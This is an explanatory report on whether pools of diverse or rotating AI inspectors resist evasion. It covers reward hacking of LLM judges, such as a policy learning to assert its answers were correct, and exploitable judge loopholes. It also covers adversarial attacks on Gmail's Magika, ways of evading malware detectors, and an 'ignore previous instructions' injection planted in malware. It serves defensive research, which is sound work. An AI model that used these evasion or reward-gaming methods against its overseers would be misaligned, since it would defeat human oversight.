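Like attacks on several image models at once, training a policy against a panel's average score indicates how a level 2 evader would do against a rotation that uses each panel member equally often. Rotation would make the reward noisier, however.

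Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. An evaluator saw each problem and answer, but not the correct solution, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". At first, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to insist that its answers were right instead of working them out.

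They then used four evaluators: the policy itself and three fixed models from different developers. The reward averaged the logarithms of their probabilities, so one low score could reduce it sharply. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. Even so, accuracy collapsed late in training, as it had with one evaluator. The reward was smoother, but the policy again found empty reasoning that most of the four endorsed. An evaluator drawn at random from the four would have wrongly accepted most of the same answers. Rentschler and Roberts did not test whether a fifth evaluator would also have accepted them. Because one of the four was the policy itself, a more independent panel might have delayed the collapse.

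Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator received the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it received 1%. An inspectorate could try something similar by investigating one case in a hundred thoroughly enough to establish what happened. But the correct answers helped here because they affected the policy's reward during training. A laboratory that trains privately against copies of the inspectors would leave the correct answers out, so thorough investigations would have to work by catching or deterring violations.

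### How different the judges need to be

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied which differences between evaluators matter. They used reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers usually pretrain these models on a large body of general text, then fine-tune them on the preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models of each size from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

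All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on answers that a policy had selected to score well. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, and two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked an answer rated it too highly, whereas models with different pretraining gave it a lower score. Inspectors fine-tuned from the same base model may therefore accept each other's mistakes, even if different teams fine-tune them.

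Panels of five showed the same effect. In a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. This rose to 87.3% with a panel whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with a panel whose members were pretrained separately. These gains are modest, and the larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the panels' errors. A language model that was not trained on this data found more cases in which training had made the answers worse.

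Eisenstein and colleagues found five errors that all five members of a panel shared, even when the members had been pretrained separately. A policy trained to be helpful turned about half of its answers into lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. One trained to summarize doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages twice as long from the source, while one trained to be factually accurate wrote very short summaries and left out numbers. Panels helped little in the factual accuracy task, probably because a policy could easily satisfy every member by saying less. An inspected laboratory might similarly write reports so vague that no inspector can find a contradiction.

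The reward models in this experiment shared an architecture and a source of text, so inspectors from unrelated developers could differ more from one another. But Eisenstein and colleagues think the deeper problem is that training a policy moves its answers far from the reward models' training data, where all the reward models may apply the same mistaken rule.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such shared errors limit a panel. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores reduces the variance by as much as averaging the scores of

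J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

fully independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or 1.8. (A later section covers measurements on panels that no policy is trying to fool.)

Now suppose an evader generates K answers and submits the one with the highest panel score. If the judges' errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and no bias for that prompt, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

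σ · √(2 ln K / J_eff)

on average. With 32 answers and σ = 1, the limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.15 for four judges with a correlation of 0.56, and 1.32 for four independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would lower it only to 1.97. Searching through more answers raises the limit slowly, by about 41% if the evader tries 1,000 instead of 32.

These limits cover an evader that picks from a finite set of answers. They also apply to one that adapts each answer to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions. Afrin and Shihab warn that fully training a policy can violate those conditions, and the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment is a reason to take the warning seriously.

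Disagreement among judges cannot reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount h, their scores are the same as if the answer were better by h and the judges had not made that error. No statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so a defender who investigates only when judges disagree will miss the violations that all of them miss. The defender needs outside evidence of the truth, as in the mathematics experiment.

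### Predicting which weakness a policy finds

A judge can have many weaknesses, but a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the right kind of answer by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers the policy gives per training step, p is the share that follow a certain pattern, and a is the probability that the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards per step when training begins.

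The test used a small model solving mathematics problems and 14 known patterns, such as meaningless symbols or bare claims that an answer is correct. In one run, the model produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers containing the pattern, was 3.33 per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.35. The model exploited the first pattern, although the judge was less vulnerable to it than to the second.

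In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the policy exploited a weakness in the judge. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. The time until exploitation fell roughly in proportion as exposure rose, and the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. All 12 runs used hard problems, where the policy earned few honest rewards, so each undeserved one counted for more.

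Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by adding them to the policy's earlier training data. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model followed any of them, and when trained for 300 steps without the planted patterns, it exploited nothing. The results are therefore better evidence for the prediction than for how often policies find weaknesses unaided. But a laboratory that wanted to evade an inspector could plant patterns deliberately.

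The judge Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 85% of problems, and a smaller judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted it on 63%. The model that R1-Distill-Verifier was fine-tuned from accepted it on only 13%, and two other judges almost never did. Differences in fine-tuning alone can thus greatly affect a particular weakness, even if they did little for Eisenstein and colleagues' panels.

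These differences suggest how rotation could protect against exploits learned in training. Suppose a policy writes such an answer 2% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.85, or about 4.3, if Qwen3.6-35B always judges, but about 1.5 if the defender rotates equally between that judge and the two resistant ones. This is below the exposure of every pattern that a policy exploited first, although a pattern that starts this low can still take over later in training. Nobody has tested this prediction with a rotating judge, and Lyu and colleagues did not test their trained policies on other judges. Always using a resistant judge would protect even better, unless it had other weaknesses.

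Blocking one weakness at a time delayed exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A policy can also switch patterns without any blocking. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first. In three of those runs, the later pattern's exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46.

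### A tactic that outlived the policy that found it

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a policy solely to beat the Go-playing program KataGo. The policy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People could then use the same weakness.

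The researchers also tested the policy against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won about 6% of games against Leela Zero and about 4% against ELF OpenGo. By these figures alone, the attack barely transferred, and a defender picking one of the three programs at random would have lost about 36% of games instead of 97%.

But the idea behind the attack transferred much better than the policy did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the tactic by studying the policy's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, and used the same approach to beat Leela Zero. Training had fitted the policy's moves to KataGo's responses, whereas Pelrine could adjust to whatever the other program did. A laboratory could therefore do better against held-out inspectors than a frozen policy does, because its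 engineers could work out why the policy passes and adapt the idea to each inspector.

The weakness proved difficult to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already trained the program on positions that show the tactic, but a newly trained opponent beat that version 91% of the time. The second trained KataGo against a series of opponents, each of which had adapted to the latest version, and a further opponent still won 81% of its games. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch, the kind of change a defender might make to diversify a pool. An opponent trained against the new program still won 78% of the time.

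## A deployed system: the file classifier in Gmail and studies of malware detection

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify the type of each attached file. Google had published the network's code and parameters, and Gmail ran the same version, so an evader could test attacks on an exact copy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this network and then tried six ways of making Gmail's private version differ from the public one. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, had advance permission from Gmail's team and sent malware only to their own accounts.

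### Misleading the file classifier

Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would take too much computation. Gmail therefore first compares a file with the signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including Magika, then send it to a scanner that specializes in PDFs, Windows programs or some other type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the file goes to a poorly suited scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

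Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues adapted the gradient search that had produced the 2023 jailbreak strings and used it to choose which of these bytes to change. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognized. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify about 90% of them.

Many of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers then changed only parts that programs ignore, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. They still fooled Magika at least 90% of the time on each of seven common formats by changing 13 bytes.

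They also got one malicious PDF through Gmail. They chose a sample that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appears to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner without using Magika. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. One success shows that the attack was possible, but not how often a criminal could have used it.

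### Five ordinary differences

The evader in the next tests is at level 3, so it knows Magika's design and training procedure but not the private model's parameters. When it has several surrogates, it attacks them together, as in the image experiments.

The simplest defence is to retrain Magika from a new random seed and keep the new model private. An attack that changed ten bytes to fool one surrogate, which the evader had trained from a different seed, succeeded on the private model only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. Training a second surrogate from another seed helped the evader considerably, and with enough surrogates the attack became almost as effective as a direct one. An evader with few surrogates could also compensate by changing more bytes.

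A new architecture further reduced transfer from a single surrogate. The evader responded by training surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, and its success rate rose again. Nasr and colleagues think a defender with a lot of computing power might still stay ahead. But every model in this test was a variation on Magika's design, so the result is weak evidence about a pool that combines, for example, a neural network with decision trees.

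Next, the defender shifted each of the three segments the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the new positions secret. Attacks built on one surrogate became much less effective. The evader then trained up to 4,096 surrogates that each read slightly different segments, and attacks built against all of them together succeeded more than 90% of the time. An evader who could query the private model needed fewer surrogates. This evader sent files with their contents shifted by various amounts, used the answers to narrow down the likely segments, and trained surrogates to match.

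The shifted segments probably failed to protect the model because they overlap so much. If one model reads bytes 1 to 512 and another reads bytes 101 to 612, they share 412 bytes, and altering any of those changes the input to both.

These three defences have little effect on accuracy, but the fourth, adversarial training, lowers it. Nasr and colleagues trained the private model on correctly labelled files that had been altered to fool the public one. The trained model resisted attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples had, but nearly all larger attacks succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training examples had ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15. Even a small drop affects millions of Gmail users. The evader can also use adversarial training on its surrogates.

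Hardening worked better in the image experiments, where the rules limited how much the evader could alter a photograph. Someone sending malware has no such limit, because a PDF with a thousand altered bytes in its comments looks and works the same. Similarly, an inspected laboratory can rename every variable in a program if renaming a few isn't enough.

The fifth defence changes the public model instead of the private one. The defender retrains the version it publishes so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. In training, it minimizes

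classification loss + λ · (similarity of the two models' gradients),

where λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. The published model remained about as accurate as before, and attacks on it transferred less well. But the evader knew the method and used it to make many variants of the public model. As it added variants, the number of bytes it had to change for 90% success fell sharply. Dissimilar gradients had protected the private model mainly against an evader with a single surrogate, as the theory would suggest.

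### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence based on AES, a standard encryption method. AES puts 16 bytes at a time through several rounds of substitution and mixing that depend on a secret key. A fully encrypted file would look random, and the network could not learn to classify it. They therefore applied only one round and trained the private model on files scrambled this way.

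The evader attacked the private model by training 512 surrogates, each with its own key and random seed, and looking for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing 50 bytes at random also causes the private model to make mistakes. One round of scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, though further rounds reduce accuracy considerably. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

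A key works when other differences between models fail because it makes the same edit to a file change each model's input in an unrelated way. An attack on many surrogates relies on a weakness that they share with the private model. Models with different seeds, architectures or reading positions still receive the same byte values and learn similar patterns from them. With different keys, an edit that pushes one surrogate towards the wrong answer usually does nothing useful to another, and over hundreds of surrogates these effects mostly cancel out.

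The evader could succeed if one of its surrogates had the right key, but it can't try enough keys to make that likely. A standard AES key has at least 128 bits, which allows at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The secret reading positions also had many possible combinations, but the evader didn't need the right one, because a few thousand overlapping variants covered most of what the combinations had in common. The overlap between any two versions of an inspector therefore matters more than the number of possible versions.

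The two results are not strictly comparable, since the evader had up to 4,096 surrogates when the reading positions were secret but only 512 when the key was. Under any one key, identical blocks of 16 bytes always produce identical output, which is probably how the network can still learn to recognize the opening of a PDF. An evader might therefore do better by copying whole blocks from genuine files of another type than by searching for individual bytes to change, because every model, whatever its key, would have learned to associate those blocks with that type.

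Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an evader can still succeed by obtaining the key and parameters or by making enough queries, and that attacks built on entirely unrelated models might also transfer. They claim only that access to the public version of Magika no longer helps the evader. This is still valuable, because Google can publish a model for others to study without giving evaders a copy to practise on.

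They also doubt that the method suits every task. Files of different types differ conspicuously, so a network can tell them apart even after scrambling, but this may not hold where the patterns are subtler. Deciding whether a program implements a forbidden training method is much subtler. A language model trained on ordinary text could not read scrambled code, and training one from scratch on scrambled text would be very expensive and might not work. A treaty body could more easily use keyed models for narrow tasks, such as sorting files or flagging unusual patterns in electricity use.

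Someone also has to guard the key, which, unlike the draw in a rotation, must stay secret for as long as the model is in use. The defence fails against a level 2 evader, and a state that insists on examining every inspector before accepting it would be one.

### Rotating malware detectors

Magika was a single model that the defender could replace with a private variant. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, studied rotation itself, and later revised the paper. In the revised version, Rashid and Such tested four defences:

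- DeepMTD comes from the team behind the road-sign defence described earlier, and likewise uses a panel of 20 altered copies of one network.
- Morphence, also described earlier, had four networks in this test instead of ten.
- MTDeep, the game from the theory of rotation, had five networks to draw from.
- StratDef draws from models of different families, not only neural networks, and chooses them partly to limit transfer. Rashid and Such designed it themselves.

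Rashid and Such used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. As in the earlier malware experiments, the detectors receive each program as a list of yes-or-no properties. The evader could add properties in all three collections, but could remove them only from the Android apps. Rashid and Such altered only these lists, not the programs. They followed rules about which changes would leave malware working, but did not check this by running modified programs.

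In the first attack, the evader trained a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine as surrogates. It submitted a disguised program only if the program fooled at least three of them. In one version, the evader had the defender's training data and needed no queries to build its surrogates. In another, it had no training data and learned from the defence's verdicts on up to about 1,500 programs.

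The second attack used no surrogates. The evader copied properties one after another from harmless programs into a piece of malware, and queried the defence until the malware passed or the queries ran out. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, using the defender's training data | 55% or more against the rotating defences | Mostly over 80% | Over 95% against the weakest defences, 0% against StratDef |
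| Transfer, using the defence's verdicts | 56% on average, 96% at most | 50% on average, 96% at most | 13% on average, 42% at most |
| Direct queries, random order | 72% on average, 99% at most | 90% on average, 100% at most | 69% on average, 91% at most |

The averages are only roughly comparable, because the averages for transfer using verdicts include older and weaker versions of the attack, and the averages for direct queries include defences that do not rotate. The transfer rates also cover only programs that had already fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that an evader could disguise this way.

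Allowing the evader only to add properties made transfer much harder on the Windows programs, but it gave far less protection against direct queries. The evader beat most defences with an average of fewer than 150 queries. On SLEIPNIR, it needed 44% fewer queries when it knew which properties were most common in harmless programs and copied those first. An inspector that returns verdicts freely would therefore be at risk even if attacks seldom transferred to it.

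Reusing the same disguise worked much less often. Rashid and Such looked for sets of changes that had disguised more than one program. On average, these evaded the defences 20% of the time on DREBIN and less than 5% of the time on the other two datasets. They did not search for a change designed to work on many programs, so an evader who did could probably succeed more often.

### Why the rotation failed

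The defences often did not rotate. MTDeep's calculation assigned all of the probability to a single network, so that network answered every query. The theory of rotation shows that this can be the right choice when one model is better than the rest, but it leaves the evader only one model to beat. DeepMTD made new copies only when idle, and its answers hardly varied in the tests. Morphence replaced its networks only after 1,000 queries, long after most attacks had finished.

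Rashid and Such checked this by submitting each successful disguise 100 times. Against every defence except StratDef, each one passed all 100 times. Against StratDef, disguises from the transfer attack passed an average of 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR.

These differences matter a great deal when inspections repeat. A program that passes 95% of the time has a 60% chance of surviving ten independent checks, while one that passes 53% of the time has a chance of about 0.2%. These rates are averages, and more programs would survive if some disguises always pass and others rarely do, which could be the case. Still, StratDef on the Windows programs is a fairly good example of rotation working as it should in an audit.

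Even when a defence did change its models, an evader could work out when. Rashid and Such sent the same program to Morphence 10,000 times and inferred from the timing of changes in the verdict that Morphence replaced its networks roughly every 1,000 queries. An evader who knows this can finish an attack between two replacements. Rashid and Such recommend that defenders change models at times that users can't influence and assume that evaders will discover the settings.

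The pools were also too uniform. DeepMTD had the most models but was among the easiest to evade, probably because all of them came from one network. StratDef resisted transferred attacks best overall, and Rashid and Such credit both its mixture of model families and its switching between models. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits with other evidence. Demontis and colleagues found that random forests resisted attacks in Android malware detection when the evader could change only a few properties. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1% of transferred attacks succeeded against StratDef when the evader had built its surrogates from verdicts, but attacks that queried StratDef directly often succeeded.

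A panel that flags a program if any of its members flags it held up well too. It blocked most attacks on all three collections, but raised many more false alarms than most of the other defences.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, went further by training a policy to evade Android malware detectors in general. The policy chooses how to modify an app and when to query the detector, and receives only verdicts. It succeeded an average of 78.8% of the time against seven detectors, and it transferred to detectors and descriptions of apps it had not been trained on. The policy still needs to query each new detector, so it transfers a method of finding disguises rather than a finished disguise. This resembles the Go tactic that a human player learned from one program's defeats and then adapted for use against another program. Rotation offers little protection against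 such a method if the evader can query the whole pool.

### What real evaders do

The evidence so far in this section comes from researchers attacking real or realistic systems. There is less evidence about actual attackers, and little of it involves gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reported that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

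The 100 evasive phishing pages mentioned near the start also come from Apruzzese and colleagues. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or logo. These tricks may well work on many detectors, since any model that looks for a company's logo will struggle if the logo isn't there. The team could not rule out that some pages came from a gradient search. It also examined only pages the detector was unsure about, so the sample would miss a more skilful evader whose pages the detector confidently passed.

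Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. One person working alone finished in 12 days. The winners had planned to train surrogates but switched to using their expertise to alter the pages' code because this needed fewer queries. The detectors returned numerical scores, which a treaty inspector could withhold.

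Criminals also pay to test their malware against whole pools of antivirus engines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (2018) describes a service that ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and told thousands of users whether antivirus software would detect their malware. According to Trend Micro (2018), a security company that helped the investigation, the service covered more than 30 antivirus engines. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer. The developer of another malware program, Citadel, built the service into a toolkit, and Citadel went on to infect over 11 million computers.

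Legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies, but Scan4you promised not to. Its customers paid to test their files in private, as a laboratory could with its own copies of the inspectors. They did not need gradients or surrogate models, because they could test each version against the real products and keep changing it until enough products missed it. An evader like this can search for a version that evades every inspector in the pool before submitting anything, and choosing an inspector at random then adds little protection.

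Similar services kept operating after that prosecution. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized one called AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as large-scale, along with two linked sites that disguised malware for customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025) reports evidence connecting the services to known ransomware groups. Dutch police called such disguising services an "essential step in deploying malware", according to The Record.

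Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI model examining it to ignore its previous instructions. The attack failed against the models the researchers report testing, and the sample looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment. An evader can add such instructions with almost no effort and aim them at every language model in a pool at once.

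Other attackers hide malicious content from the inspector. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every security layer at five companies before employees reported them. Many of the phishing sites tried to detect automated visitors so they could hide their content from security software. Other messages used QR codes, which employees scan with personal phones that the company's defences don't cover. Attackers had also registered many sites weeks in advance, because security products often treat new sites as suspicious.

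Large companies respond by checking more than the content. Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first three check for signs of automation, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before any model examines the post itself. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they learn little from each failure. An attack tuned to the content model would not change how old the account is or how quickly it posts.

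It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to an inspected laboratory. Most criminals can choose among many victims and have little reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. In 2022 the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said that the expensive part for criminals was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognizable trace, rather than finding an adversarial example. An AI laboratory already has the engineers and computers to build such a tool, and might have only one inspectorate to evade.

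## Measurements: how often independently built systems err together

If every inspector in the pool already misses a certain kind of violation, a laboratory can submit that kind undisguised, and whichever inspector is drawn will miss it. The laboratory's chances of success depend on how often separately built systems make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Software engineers began measuring this in the 1980s, and researchers have recently made similar measurements on language models.

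### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority output is used as the result. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs.

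Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program that passed 200 trial cases on the same million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

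The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the result.

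Some of these faults came from overlooking a geometric case. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

By Knight and Leveson's counts, a random pair of programs failed together in about 13 of every million cases, 36 times as often as independence predicts. Joint failures were still uncommon. When one program failed, another picked at random failed with it less than 2% of the time. One program accounts for half of all the failures, but even without it that share could not exceed 4%.

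Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs would have done by majority vote. On average, the groups still failed about a tenth as often as single programs, according to the 2001 review *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini. But some groups did considerably worse than some single programs.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually, that 200 trial cases were too few, and that the task was too small for programmers to find different solutions. They also cited a UCLA study in which testers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance.

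Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed so many algorithms that it left programmers little room to differ. Their own programs failed in 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA cases may have been harder. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

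The reply is convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. They agreed that using students and small programs limits what anyone can conclude about industry. Whether stricter development would reduce shared failures remained open because the critics had no data on it.

### The experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents from several companies. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

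Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent this. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, there were 81 in which the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting in threes cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

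Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so a pool of one model with several prompts would probably offer little variety.

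### Why isolation does not produce independence

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained how systems can fail together even if their builders never communicate. Imagine every system that developers might build with the same methods, and let d(x) be the share of them that fail on case x. Two systems built separately both fail on that case with probability d(x)². Averaged over all cases, the probability of joint failure is

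E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

The first term is the rate at which both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of d is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least that high, and it is higher whenever some cases are harder than others.

Suppose d is 0.02 on 90% of violations and 0.6 on the remaining 10%. An inspector then misses 7.8% of violations on average. If two inspectors' misses were independent, 0.6% of violations would get past both. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.6%. A violation that the first inspector misses is probably a hard one, so the second misses it too 47% of the time.

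These figures assume that violations occur at random, but a laboratory can choose which ones to commit. If it commits only hard ones, a single inspector drawn from the pool misses 60% of them, and two inspectors both miss 36%. Adding inspectors built with the same methods to the pool doesn't change the 60%, although repeated audits by different inspectors would eventually catch most of these violations.

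Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to systems built with different methods. If method A has difficulty d_A and method B has difficulty d_B, one system from each fails on the same case with probability

E[d_A · d_B] = E[d_A] · E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two systems then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The table continues the example with a method B that is as good as A on average, but for which a different tenth of the cases is hard.

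| Share of violations | Missed by an inspector from A | Missed by an inspector from B | Missed by two inspectors from A | Missed by one from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 36% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 60% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| All | 7.8% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 0.27% |

Rotating between the two methods also helps. If the defender chooses each with equal probability, a laboratory that picks the best violation for its purposes gets past the inspector 31% of the time instead of 60%.

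It is hard to know in advance which methods have different hard cases. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one only in another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. If one method is much worse than the other, two systems built with the better method may do better than one of each. For majority panels of three, mixing methods can increase failures even when all the methods are equally reliable.

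Both models assume that the builders work in isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, examined what happens when they don't. If a manager corrects a mistake in the specification and tells every team, this removes a likely cause of shared failures but may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Some communication could therefore make a set of systems safer even though it makes them more alike. Developers of inspectors would face the same trade-off in deciding whether to tell each other which violations their models miss.

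### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

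Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A defender who chooses the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety in errors than expected.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. A grader tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Less accurate models therefore received inflated grades, especially those from the grader's own company. If a laboratory writes its code with one company's model, an AI inspector from the same company might miss mistakes or violations that another company's inspector would catch.

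The agreement figures don't apply directly to inspectors that only pass or flag a case, because two such inspectors that are both wrong about a case must have given the same verdict. The relevant measurement for them is how often they are wrong about the same cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families err together. The models decided whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same sentence pairs and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391. By the formula already applied to panels under training, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges, the nine models were equivalent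 to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were also weak evidence, since 9.1% of them were wrong.

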